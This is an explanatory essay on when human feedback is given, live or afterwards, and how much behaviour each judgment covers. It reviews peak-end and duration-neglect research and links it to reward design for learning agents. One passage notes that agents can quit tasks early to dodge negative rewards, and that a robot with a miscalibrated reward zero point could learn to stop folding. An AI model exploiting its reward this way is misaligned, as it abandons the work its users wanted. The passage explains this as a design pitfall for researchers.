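# Rating as it happens or judging afterwards: moment-to-moment and retrospective human feedback for agents

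## When people are asked to judge, and how much each judgment covers

Moment-to-moment feedback is an evaluation that a person gives while an experience or behaviour is still going on. Retrospective feedback comes after it has ended, and the two often disagree. Psychologists often collect both from the same people, for instance by asking patients to report their pain every minute during a procedure and later to judge the whole procedure. When engineers train artificial agents from human judgments, a trainer can respond to a robot or a game-playing program as it acts, or watch a recording afterwards and decide how good the behaviour was.

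*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as a running example. Suppose the robot spends ten minutes on a basket of laundry. It folds four shirts well, drops the fifth on the floor, and finishes with a neat pile of towels. Its owner could watch and tap thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a phone as it handles each item. She could also watch a recording that evening and rate every fold. Or she could give the whole job a single score, such as seven out of ten.

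Those ten minutes are an episode, meaning a bounded stretch of experience or behaviour. The owner can give momentary ratings while the episode is running or retrospective ratings once it is over. She separately chooses the grain, which is how much behaviour one judgment covers, from a single fold to the full ten minutes. Her live taps and her marks on the replay differ only in timing, while her marks on the replay and her seven out of ten differ only in grain. The live taps and the seven out of ten differ in both, so a disagreement between them could mean that she forgot something or merely that ten minutes are hard to summarise in one number.

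The timing of a judgment is easy to confuse with how much behaviour it covers, because live ratings usually cover small pieces of behaviour and late ratings usually cover larger ones. Even the careful classification by Metz and colleagues, which sorts human feedback along nine dimensions, leaves out timing. Their "temporal granularity" describes how much behaviour a judgment covers, from a single state through segments and episodes to an agent's entire behaviour. The dimension closest to timing is engagement, which separates feedback that people volunteer from feedback that a system requests. But either kind can come early or late, since an owner can volunteer a complaint a week afterwards and an app can request a rating in the middle of a task.

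### Where the cases fall

Most combinations of timing and scope have been tried. Patients, film viewers and people undergoing painful finger pressure have rated their feelings moment by moment and then given an overall rating. Researchers have prompted students to report their feelings during a spring-break trip, then asked them about the whole trip once they were home. In machine learning, TAMER, COACH and GUIDE use feedback that a person gives while an agent acts. In other methods, people compare short recorded clips of behaviour. People rating chat assistants have judged single messages, the separate steps of a finished answer, and whole conversations whose consequences were already known.

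| What one judgment covers | While the episode runs | After it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| A moment or a step | Reports during medical procedures, cold water, finger pressure and films; audience dials; prompts on holiday; TAMER, COACH and GUIDE | Couples who turn a dial while watching a recording of their own conversation; annotators who rate recordings of other people; marks on each step of a chat assistant's finished answer |
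| A segment or a message | Ratings of single messages during a chat | Comparisons of recorded clips |
| The whole episode | Only a verdict "so far" | Overall ratings of a procedure, a film or a holiday; ratings of a chat once the outcome is known |

The top right cell holds the mixed case, in which people rate a replay step by step. This cell is small but important because it shows what happens when people judge afterwards but still rate each step. The bottom left cell is almost empty because nobody can judge a whole episode until it has finished.

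Where some ratings belong in the grid depends on what counts as the episode. A user who rates an assistant's third message has finished the message but not the conversation. The grid treats the conversation as the episode, so this rating counts as momentary. Placement also depends on whose episode it is. A film viewer who reports her own feelings is rating something that is happening to her, whereas an annotator who watches the same screen and rates a stranger's anger is rating something that is already over. Pref-GUIDE, a later variant of GUIDE, turns live ratings into comparisons between segments, which changes how much each data point covers without requiring new human judgments.

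### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

Economists mostly use "utility" to mean the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, and they infer it from those choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call this decision utility in *Back to Bentham?* and contrast it with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's older idea of utility as pleasure and pain. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode was moment by moment, while remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been.

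They give the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is again indifferent between the two. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him even though their experienced utility differs.

People may remember their experiences less accurately than they suppose. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people can learn from experience to maximise only the utility they remember. If that memory is distorted, their next choice will be too. They argue that the distortion follows a regular pattern. The average of how people felt at the most intense moment and at the end predicts their later judgment well (the peak-end rule), while the length of the episode has little effect (duration neglect). They found this pattern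 in colonoscopy patients, among others.

Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end. They argue that the awful noise ruined only the memory, not the whole experience as people say, because the half hour of pleasure had already happened. They also divide looking back into two steps, retrieving the feelings and integrating them into one evaluation, and either can go wrong. These steps correspond quite well to timing and grain, since retrieval is a problem when people judge late and integration is a problem when they judge a lot at once.

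Some evidence suggests that combining moments into an overall judgment introduces error even when memory is not involved. Kahneman and colleagues mention experiments in which people judged hypothetical profiles of a painful episode one at a time. Most followed the peak-end rule, though they had no pain of their own to remember. When people chose directly between a long and a short profile, almost all avoided the one with the extra pain. If these results hold generally, a perfect recording would not prevent the shortcut, at least when people are asked "how bad was it overall?"

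Dividing an experience into smaller parts can also improve judgments made afterwards. In the day reconstruction method, people split the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Kahneman and Riis report that 1,018 working women in Texas produced ratings whose overall distribution and daily rhythm matched earlier results from experience sampling, in which a device prompts people to report their feelings at intervals during the day. The match is between group patterns, so it doesn't show whether individual women remembered their own days correctly.

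### Adding up the moments

If the feedback consists of momentary ratings, someone still has to combine them. Suppose a person rates discomfort once a minute in four episodes, from 0 (none) to 10 (unbearable).

| Episode | Ratings | Sum | Mean | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 5, 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 6 |
| C | 2, 2, 9, 2, 2 | 17 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

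B contains everything in A plus two more unpleasant minutes, so anyone who wants less discomfort should take A. Of the three measures, only the sum ranks A as milder. The peak-end average gets this wrong because B ends better. The mean also gets it wrong, though less obviously. Adding another minute at 8 to A, or another hundred, would leave its mean at 8. Averaging momentary ratings therefore discards duration as completely as memory seems to, and a researcher who treats the mean as the true record of an experience has built duration neglect into the benchmark.

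C and D are equally long, so C is milder by both the sum and the mean. D is milder by the peak-end average, because C's single bad minute makes up half of C's score. A preference for B over A is weak evidence for the peak-end rule, since a person who averaged every minute would also prefer B. A preference for D over C is stronger evidence, because both the sum and the mean favor C.

Kahneman and Riis recommend ranking the well-being of people and populations by the mean or median of their momentary ratings. This is reasonable when every record covers the same span, such as a waking day, but it fails for medical procedures that last five minutes for one patient and fifty for another.

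The sum has conditions of its own. Kahneman and colleagues prove that, under a short list of axioms, the total utility of an episode that lasts from time 0 to time T must rank episodes by

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

where u(t) is the momentary rating at time t and v is a function that never decreases and leaves zero at zero. In words: convert each rating into a value, then add up the values over time. What the axioms demand of the ratings is easiest to see by breaking the demands one at a time.

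First, the person has to use one scale throughout, with zero always meaning neither pleasant nor unpleasant. An 8 must mean the same in the first minute as in the third, and the same in A as in B. Suppose the rater had really been using 5 for neutral. Subtracting 5 from every rating turns A into 3, 3, 3 and B into 3, 3, 3, 0, −1. The sums are now 9 and 8, so B has become the milder episode, although only the zero point has changed. Moving the zero shifts every mean by the same amount, so means keep their order. Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise a neutral state reliably, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. They grant that a constant scale is too much to expect across very different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

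The moments must also be comparable with one another. If the ratings give only an order, so that 9 is worse than 5 by some unknown amount, the function v has to supply the missing distances, and the choice of v can change whether C or D comes out worse. C's raw ratings add up to less than D's. If real discomfort grows with the cube of the rating, C's brief spike brings its total to 761, against 625 for D's five dull minutes. One can drop v and add the raw numbers only when equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in feeling. The theory also gives every minute the same weight wherever it falls. B played backwards, as 4, 5, 8, 8, 8, has the same sum as before, although its peak-end average rises from 6 to 8.

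The most demanding requirement is that each rating include everything that matters about its moment, including the effects of what came before and the anticipation of what comes next. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, criticizes the theory on this point with the example of John, who plays a football match and drinks a beer. If he plays first, he rates the match 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the match, played on a full stomach, −3, for a total of 2. The order surely matters, so it is hard to see how a theory that ignores it can be right.

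Kahneman and Riis reply that the order of events matters in this type of case, but the −3 already reflects the full stomach, so the ratings of 5 and −3 can be added in either order. Mitrouchev is not satisfied, and suggests that the assumption is plausible only for episodes far enough apart that one does not affect the other. Kahneman and Riis's reply seems logically right, but it puts a heavy burden on the rater, who has to account for every influence on the moment in one number, on the spot.

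Even when all the conditions hold, it is not obvious that the sum is what people should care about. With Riis, Kahneman withdrew his earlier view that retrospective evaluations are just flawed indicators of experience, because people act on them and care about the story of their lives. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he went further, saying that most people want satisfaction with the remembered story more than they want good moments. So a gap between momentary and retrospective ratings does not by itself show which is mistaken.

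### The same sum for agents

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, rests on a very similar sum. At each step the agent is in a state, which for the laundry robot includes the position of the shirt and of its own gripper. It takes an action, such as pulling a sleeve across, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. An episode leaves behind a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short continuous piece of one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition of the return of a trajectory, the quantity whose expected value the agent tries to make as large as possible:

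$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here τ is the trajectory, H its number of steps, and R(s, a) the reward for action a in state s. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, every step counts equally, as every minute does for Kahneman. A smaller γ makes later steps count for less. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward formula, so a person gives evaluative feedback instead. This feedback tells the agent how good its behaviour was without showing it what to do. Engineers often use it to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts the evaluation a person would give, so that the agent can keep practising when nobody is watching.

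The problem with the zero point arises here too. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. If every fold earns the robot something between −3 and −1, its best policy is to stop folding. A strict trainer whose neutral point is higher than the designer assumed could accidentally teach the robot to stop.

It may also be wrong to add up human feedback given moment to moment. An owner who taps thumbs-up as the robot smooths out a sleeve may mean that this instant was good, or that smoothing the sleeve will lead to a well-folded shirt. In the second case, her tap already includes the later steps, and adding it to the taps for those steps counts the same success twice. A rating at the end avoids the double counting but makes it hard to work out which earlier steps the feedback refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. Metz and colleagues note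 that someone may rate an entire episode while really responding to one salient part of it. For example, an owner who gives the robot seven out of ten may be responding mostly to the shirt on the floor.

Kahneman and colleagues claim that real-time measures avoid the biases of memory, but live, fine-grained rating requires someone to be present the whole time. Kaufmann and colleagues confine their survey to methods in which the agent does not wait for the person and the person need not be continuously present, which they regard as key to making such training practical. Kahneman and Riis call experience sampling quite impractical for comparing whole populations because it places such a heavy burden on participants. Live raters also take time to react, so a thumbs-down that arrives two seconds late may be applied to the next shirt, even though the robot folded that one well.

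Two questions therefore apply to every cell of the grid. Does this way of collecting judgments avoid the shortcuts raters take when judging from memory, or do they take similar shortcuts at a smaller scale? And how much attention does it require, and how much lag and noise does it add?

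## Cold water and colonoscopy: pain rated minute by minute, then remembered

To test whether memory distorts an experience, researchers need a record of the experience to compare the memory with. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students at the University of California hold a hand in cold water while turning a knob to show how uncomfortable it was.

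Each student went through two trials, one with each hand. In the short trial he kept his hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then went on for another 30 while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. The knob controlled a row of lights that gave a score from 0 to 14, and a computer logged the score every second. The researchers varied which trial came first. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32, 22 (69 percent) chose the long one, although the short one would have minimised their pain.

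In the live ratings, the two trials were almost identical for the first minute, with average scores of 8.44 and 8.34 at the 60-second mark. Discomfort then fell by an average of 2.65 points in the long trial. Of the 21 students whose score dropped by two points or more, 17 chose to repeat the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and only five of them chose it. A researcher could therefore have predicted the choices fairly well from the live ratings, but only by looking at how each trial ended. Predicting that students would repeat the trial with the lower total score would have been wrong for 22 of the 32.

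Forgetting explains only part of this. When the experimenter asked which trial had lasted longer, 17 students answered correctly, nine reported no difference and six thought the long trial had been the shorter one. These answers correlated only weakly with the students' choices (0.16), while their sense of which trial had caused more discomfort overall correlated strongly with them (0.80). One student, after comparing the durations, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that most students could recall the difference in duration but did not use it.

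The students also drew a line afterwards to show how their discomfort had changed from moment to moment. Those drawings could have helped separate the effect of judging late from the effect of summing up ninety seconds in one rating, but the paper gives no results from them.

The experiment is only weak evidence for the peak-end rule, because the long trial, like episode B in the earlier table, had a better average as well as a better ending. It doesn't prove duration neglect either, since someone could give duration some weight but give the ending more. Kahneman later accepted this point in an article with two of his critics, *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000).

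Kahneman and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a task by Varey and Kahneman. People judged episodes from discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly made every five minutes. A simple combination of the highest and last ratings explained 94 percent of the variation in their judgments, and duration added only another 3 percent. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4.

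### Patients in two kinds of procedure

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied longer and more varied episodes of pain in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*. Their patients were 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hard masses such as kidney stones. The patients pointed to a number on a pain scale every 60 seconds during the procedure, then judged the total amount of pain about an hour afterwards.

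Duration did not predict remembered pain, even though the colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes and the lithotripsies between 18 and 51. According to a blog summary by Shadmehr (2013), remembered pain had a correlation of about 0.6 with peak pain and about 0.4 with pain at the end. Combining the two raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.67. The result held for both procedures, although colonoscopy hurt more at the start than at the end, while lithotripsy began mildly and got worse.

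Recency is unlikely to be the whole reason the ending counts for so much. The researchers asked some patients for new ratings six months after a colonoscopy or a year after lithotripsy, when the ending was hardly more recent than the beginning. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 for colonoscopy and 0.54 for lithotripsy, and the peak and the end still predicted the new ratings. However, the patients may partly have been remembering their earlier ratings.

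The doctor and nurse in the room also judged each colonoscopy patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings. Their judgments, too, tracked the worst and final moments but not the procedure's length. Like the people who judged a stranger's ratings, they had not felt the pain themselves, so their judgments could not have come from misremembering it as their own.

But ignoring duration may not be a mistake. Ariely and Loewenstein, the two critics in the *Joint Comment*, asked four experts whether a patient's colonoscopies tend to be equally long, and gathered that they do not. If so, a patient whose last procedure took an hour has no particular reason to expect another hour, and is right to decide by how intense the pain was. All three authors agree that a question such as "how painful was it?" usually calls for a description of the worst moment, so a patient who leaves out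 the duration may be answering the question in the normal way. Kahneman still thinks people who rely on such memories will sometimes choose things they would not want, because they store duration separately and rarely think of it unless something reminds them.

### A gentler ending, assigned at random

Correlations cannot show that a better ending causes a milder memory, because a patient with a painful ending may have had a painful procedure throughout. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) therefore varied the ending. They randomly assigned about half of 682 outpatients to an extended procedure, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but less so than what came before. Staff opened a sealed envelope with the assignment only when the instrument had reached its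 furthest point, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

Every 60 seconds, a computer prompted the patients to move a marker on a picture of a thermometer, a method taken from research on married couples. Once the drugs had worn off, the patients marked their total discomfort on a ten-centimetre line. They also ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist and two days in bed with the flu.

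| Average for each group | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first three minutes (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Pain in the middle three minutes | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the final three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain throughout | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |

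Only the differences in final pain and in both measures of memory are statistically significant. The proportion of patients who gave the procedure the worst possible rating also halved, from 6.7 to 3.3 percent. Because the researchers assigned the ending at random, these results are good evidence that the ending itself affects memory.

The two groups in this trial had about the same total pain but remembered it slightly differently. Multiplying average pain by duration gives a total of about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended group, whose procedures were less than a minute longer on average. (This is a fair estimate because average pain and duration were almost uncorrelated.) The extra minutes presumably added some discomfort for each patient who had them, but ordinary variation between the groups was large enough to hide it. People often say that the patients suffered more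 and remembered less, which describes the cold-water experiment but does not quite fit this trial.

The extended group's lower average pain is probably not enough to explain the difference in remembered discomfort. Average pain was only 0.2 points lower, whereas remembered discomfort was 0.5 points lower. The midpoint between peak and final pain was about 0.45 points lower, a much closer match, although the pain and discomfort scales may not be equivalent.

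### Average pain was the best predictor of memory

The correlations from the 2003 trial suggest the opposite of what Mind Hacks' popular 2013 article *Why you might prefer more pain* claimed, which was that the peaks and the finish define our memories more than how we felt most of the time.

| Live measure | Correlation with remembered discomfort | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain | 0.56 | 0.33 |
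| Peak pain | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Middle pain | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Final pain | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Initial pain | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Duration | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Average pain predicted both memory measures best. Final pain predicted them barely better than initial pain did, and worse than pain in the middle of the procedure. The peak-end rule leaves out the middle unless the worst moment falls there.

One could object that the rule concerns the peak and the end together, and Redelmeier and colleagues do not report a correlation for the combination. But it is possible to estimate how high it could plausibly have been. If peak and final pain were completely unrelated to each other, the best weighted combination of the two would correlate with remembered discomfort at

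$$\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.33^2} = 0.55$$

Patients with a higher peak probably also tended to have more pain at the end, so the two measures overlap and the real figure would be lower. Peak and end together probably did no better than the average, and may have done somewhat worse.

These results don't show that patients calculate averages. The average includes the peak and the end, so it reflects whatever influence they have. It also draws on about 27 ratings per patient, which makes it steadier than a single reading. Peak scores bunch together near the top of the scale, which leaves less variation to predict from, and a short spike between two prompts may have gone unrecorded. The correlations are the better evidence about which summary of a live record comes closest to what patients later report, and the average comes closest. For what causes the memory, the random assignment is better evidence,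 and it points to the ending.

The wider literature shows a similar pattern. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results in a meta-analysis and found a large correlation, 0.58, between peak-end scores and retrospective ratings (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). This effect was stronger than those of the first moment, the least intense moment, or the trend over the episode, but only about as strong as that of the overall average. Duration had essentially no effect. Since the average ignores duration too, the evidence for duration neglect is more distinctive than the evidence for the peak-end rule. The sum of the moment-to-moment ratings, which does depend on duration, is a poor account of how people remember an episode.

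Alaybek and colleagues call the peak-end rule an efficient heuristic. It may be efficient for the person remembering, since two moments represent the whole experience. It helps a researcher much less, because nobody knows which moment is the peak until the episode is over, so finding it still requires ratings throughout. The rule may also not hold for every kind of experience. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little evidence for it in children or adults when the experiences were small, simple and pleasant.

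### How much the sedative matters

Nearly nine in ten patients in the 2003 trial received midazolam, a sedative that can stop people from forming new memories while they are still awake and responsive. If it erased parts of the procedure from memory, a gap between live and remembered pain might be due more to the drug than to how people normally judge their experiences.

The amount of memory midazolam erases varies widely between studies. Brouillette, Leventhal and colleagues (1989), in *Midazolam versus diazepam for combined esophogastroduodenoscopy and colonoscopy*, gave patients enough to slur their speech, and 63 percent later reported total amnesia for their colonoscopy, compared with 20 percent after diazepam, a related sedative. Macken, Gevers and colleagues (1998), in *Midazolam versus diazepam in lipid emulsion as conscious sedation for colonoscopy*, used an average of 5.3 mg of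 midazolam. Their patients tolerated the two drugs equally well, but those on midazolam had more amnesia and recalled less pain two weeks later. In *Efficacy and safety analysis of midazolam combined with dezocine sedation and analgesia* (2023), however, 69 of the 93 midazolam patients kept a complete memory of the procedure. Fihlman, Karru and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of a transmucosal sublingual fentanyl tablet as a procedural pain treatment*, cite earlier research in which low doses of midazolam produced no amnesia.

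Most patients in the 2003 trial received fairly low doses. Just over half received 3 mg or less, about a third received between 3 and 6 mg, and 3 percent received more. The closest comparison is *Sedation and analgesia for colonoscopy* (1997), a trial of 150 outpatients that used about 2.5 mg for a 70 kg person. Many of them also received the painkiller given to most of the 2003 patients. Amnesia was not associated with how much pain the 1997 patients reported. Shorter procedures were associated with less pain, which fits poorly with duration neglect, though the longer procedures may simply have been more difficult and more painful.

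The timing of the drug is also a concern, because it could affect memory of some parts of the procedure more than others. Lee and Kim (2009), in *Superiority of split dose midazolam as conscious sedation for outpatient colonoscopy*, gave 80 patients the same total dose for their weight, either all at the start or with part held back until just before the doctor began withdrawing the instrument. A week later, the patients given the late dose remembered less of the withdrawal and reported less pain. By the same logic, a single early dose could wear off during the procedure and leave the ending as the best-remembered part, so the drug itself would produce an end effect. But if the patients in the 2003 data had remembered the ending much better than the beginning, final pain should have predicted memory much better than initial pain, and it did not.

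Redelmeier and colleagues waited for the drugs to wear off before handing out the questionnaire, and randomisation gave the two groups nearly identical doses. After they adjusted for anaesthetic use, remembered discomfort was still 4.9 against 4.4. These steps help keep the drugs from biasing the comparison between the groups, but they don't show whether a gentler ending would matter as much to someone who had taken none.

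Among the roughly 75 patients who received no anaesthetic drugs, duration still hardly predicted memory, with correlations of 0.01 for the rating and 0.12 for the ranking. That group was too small to rule out a correlation of around 0.2. The paper does not give the group's correlations for peak, final or average pain.

Ariely and Loewenstein had already raised the problem of sedation in the 1996 study, where only 17 percent of the colonoscopy patients received no drugs. They argued that such drugs disturb the sense of time, so these patients were a poor test of whether people notice duration. Kahneman replied that patients who have to answer a prompt every minute are unlikely to lose track of time, and that the doctors, who were not sedated, ignored duration too. The point about the doctors is more persuasive. Ariely and Loewenstein answered that the doctors may have allowed for the drugs'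 effects on their patients, which is possible but seems a lot to read into an overall rating. The sedation objection also doesn't apply to the cold-water experiment, in which the students received no sedative.

### Who came back

The main purpose of the 2003 trial was to test whether a better memory of a colonoscopy would make patients more willing to have another. The researchers used Ontario billing records to track who returned, with a median follow-up of 5.3 years. In the extended group 53 percent returned, compared with 48 percent in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

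The result became significant once the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one, and whether the doctor had found anything abnormal. The odds of returning (the chance of coming back divided by the chance of not coming back) were then 41 percent higher in the extended group (odds ratio 1.41, 95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.96). Adjusting was reasonable because the extended group happened to contain fewer patients with a previous colonoscopy, fewer who had come for a follow-up and more with normal findings, all of which made a return less likely. But the finding is suggestive at best, because the researchers used a stepwise procedure, which picks the strongest predictors from the data, and the confidence interval barely excludes no effect. Most of the apparent benefit was among patients with few medical reasons to return,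 43 percent of whom came back after the extended procedure and 32 percent after the standard one. Among the others, the rates were 72 and 71 percent.

Both memory measures significantly predicted who would return, but none of the live pain measures did. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy the worst of the eight experiences, 45 percent came back, compared with 64 percent of those who ranked it the least bad. This fits Kahneman's view that people choose based on what they remember.

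This result is less decisive than it sounds. Redelmeier and colleagues do not give figures for the live measures or test directly whether memory predicted return better than those measures did. A relationship can exist without reaching statistical significance. If live pain affects a patient's decision to return only through memory, and average pain correlates with memory at 0.56, then its link with returning should be a little over half as strong as memory's. Memory's link was itself modest, so the trial could easily have missed the weaker one.

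Kahneman had earlier data on choice that he and Redelmeier had accidentally left out of their 1996 paper. About a month after their colonoscopy, 89 patients said whether they would choose another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future. Their preferences had almost no correlation (0.01) with how long the procedure had lasted. The average of peak and final pain, taken from the live ratings, predicted their preferences slightly better, but Ariely and Loewenstein point out in the *Joint Comment* that it explained less than 4 percent of the variation in choice. The choice was also hypothetical, and probably few of the patients knew what a stomach X-ray was like.

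The live ratings would have predicted behaviour poorly in both hospital studies. They did much better in the cold-water experiment, perhaps because the students chose within minutes and had nothing else to consider. A patient deciding years later whether to have another colonoscopy also has to consider a doctor's advice, a family history or a worrying symptom.

We know that the students chose the more painful trial only because they rated their pain as it happened. Without those ratings, a researcher would have seen only that 22 people preferred 90 seconds of cold water to 60, and might have supposed that the last 30 seconds were pleasant. The students do not seem to have needed the knob to make this choice, since 24 of 37 chose the long trial when Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without it.

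Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a later memory, yet people who have been through both versions will generally ask for the longer one again. They doubt that the ethical question of which preference a doctor should respect has a straightforward answer. A hospital that wants to know how much its patients suffer needs ratings made during the procedure. If it only wants to know who will come back, one question afterwards takes less work and is apparently more useful. The medical chart is better still, since 67 percent of patients who had already had a colonoscopy returned for another, whichever ending they were given.

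## Film clips and finger pressure: does rating along the way change the final verdict?

In the cold-water and hospital studies, rating pain as it happened may have affected how people judged it afterwards. A patient who gave thirty ratings during a procedure might remember it differently from one who gave none. Researchers call it reactivity when rating an experience changes the experience or the later judgment of it.

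Reactivity could be a nuisance, but it could also help. If people give too much weight to the worst and last moments because they lose track of the rest, keeping a running score might make their final judgments fairer.

### Viewers who knew what they would have to judge

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed plotless film clips to 32 people at the University of California, Berkeley. Six of the clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times that length. Each person saw half the clips in short versions and the other half in long ones. While watching, they moved a slider that lit green lights for good feelings and red lights for bad ones. After each clip,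 they marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall.

Viewers who used the slider still gave little weight to length. On average, they rated the long pleasant clips at 53 out of 100 and the short ones at 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the unpleasant clips, the averages were 65 for the long versions and 55 for the short ones, but the slider ratings had also grown worse as those clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for the worst and final slider ratings, the correlation between length and overall displeasure fell from 0.25 to −0.02. They treat this figure cautiously, partly because a longer clip gives people more chances to record an extreme rating. The viewers had noticed the difference in length, since they guessed that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

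Two of the pleasant clips received lower final ratings in their longer versions. The clip of waves breaking on a beach scored 51 in the short version and 45 in the long one, although the average slider rating stayed positive throughout. The clip of a puppy playing with a flower dropped from 34 to 30. If people had been adding up their moments of pleasure, the extra waves should have raised the score.

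The slider might have caused the neglect of duration by fixing people's attention on single moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore ran a second study with 96 new participants, who watched the same clips without rating them along the way. At the end of the session, everyone ranked the clips. Half of them, the control group, had read the full ranking instructions beforehand. The other half knew only that they would later answer some questions about the experience. Fredrickson and Kahneman call the control group's condition "on-line", although this group gave no momentary ratings either. Because they knew in advance what they would have to judge, they could form an opinion of each clip while it was playing.

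The instructions were to help assemble two videotapes for future viewers, one as pleasant as possible and one with as little unpleasantness as possible. Length clearly matters here, because another minute of amputation footage makes the tape more unpleasant. The task therefore avoids the ambiguity of asking patients "how painful was it?"

| How people judged the clips | Correlation of length with verdict, pleasant clips | Correlation of length with verdict, unpleasant clips |
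|---|---|---|
| Slider throughout, overall rating after each clip | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| No slider, knew about the ranking in advance | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| No slider, did not know about the ranking | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The control group still largely neglected duration. They ranked the long version of an unpleasant clip about one place worse out of eight than the short version, while people who ranked from memory without advance notice put it only half a place worse. Advance notice may have doubled the effect of length on the rankings of unpleasant clips, but the difference between the groups is only marginally significant, and the effect was small in both.

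Because the first two rows of the table are so similar, Fredrickson and Kahneman conclude that reporting momentary feelings does not cause duration neglect. This seems right, but the groups also differed in ways that could have hidden an effect of the slider. The slider users rated their own feelings straight after each clip, whereas the others ranked the clips for "most people" at the end of the session. A better test would have the same people judge the same experience in the same way, once with continuous rating and once without.

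### A finger in a vice

In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) ran that test with 40 people, mainly graduate students. Each put a finger in a workshop vice hidden behind a curtain. The experimenter closed it until the person said it was just beginning to hurt, and used that width as the baseline. In each trial, the experimenter applied pressure in one of seven patterns, tightening the vice by up to 1.2 millimetres beyond the baseline. Three patterns were steady, at low, medium or high pressure. The other four were rising, falling, rising then falling, and falling then rising. Each pattern lasted 10, 20 or 40 seconds, making 21 trials.

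Each participant completed all 21 trials twice, once in each of two blocks. In one block they pressed arrow keys to move a cursor along a scale from 0 to 100, showing how much their finger hurt at each moment. In the other they only felt the pressure. After every trial in both blocks, they typed an overall rating on the same scale. Ariely varied which block came first and found that the order made no difference. Some participants said they had kept rating in their heads when they no longer had to, but the results showed no effect of this.

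People used the pain scale very differently, so Ariely converted each person's overall ratings to a common scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Pattern of pressure | Overall rating without continuous rating | Overall rating with continuous rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, low | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| Steady, medium | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| Steady, high | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Rising | 58.9 | 55.2 |
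| Falling | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Rising, then falling | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Falling, then rising | 56.3 | 54.6 |

The rising and falling patterns contain the same pressure in opposite orders. When people only judged afterwards, they rated rising pressure 10.6 points worse than falling pressure, a gap of more than one standard deviation. After continuous rating the gap was 3.8 points, so the rating task removed nearly two thirds of the effect of order. Ariely's explanation is that people drew on their momentary ratings when giving a verdict, which pulled the verdict towards the average of those ratings. This would narrow the gap because the average is milder than the ending when pain rises and worse than the ending when it falls.

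The steady patterns fit this explanation less well. People judged medium and high steady pressure to be worse when they had rated it continuously, even though the average of a steady pressure should be close to its final level. Perhaps people begin to ignore a pressure that never changes, and rating it keeps their attention on it.

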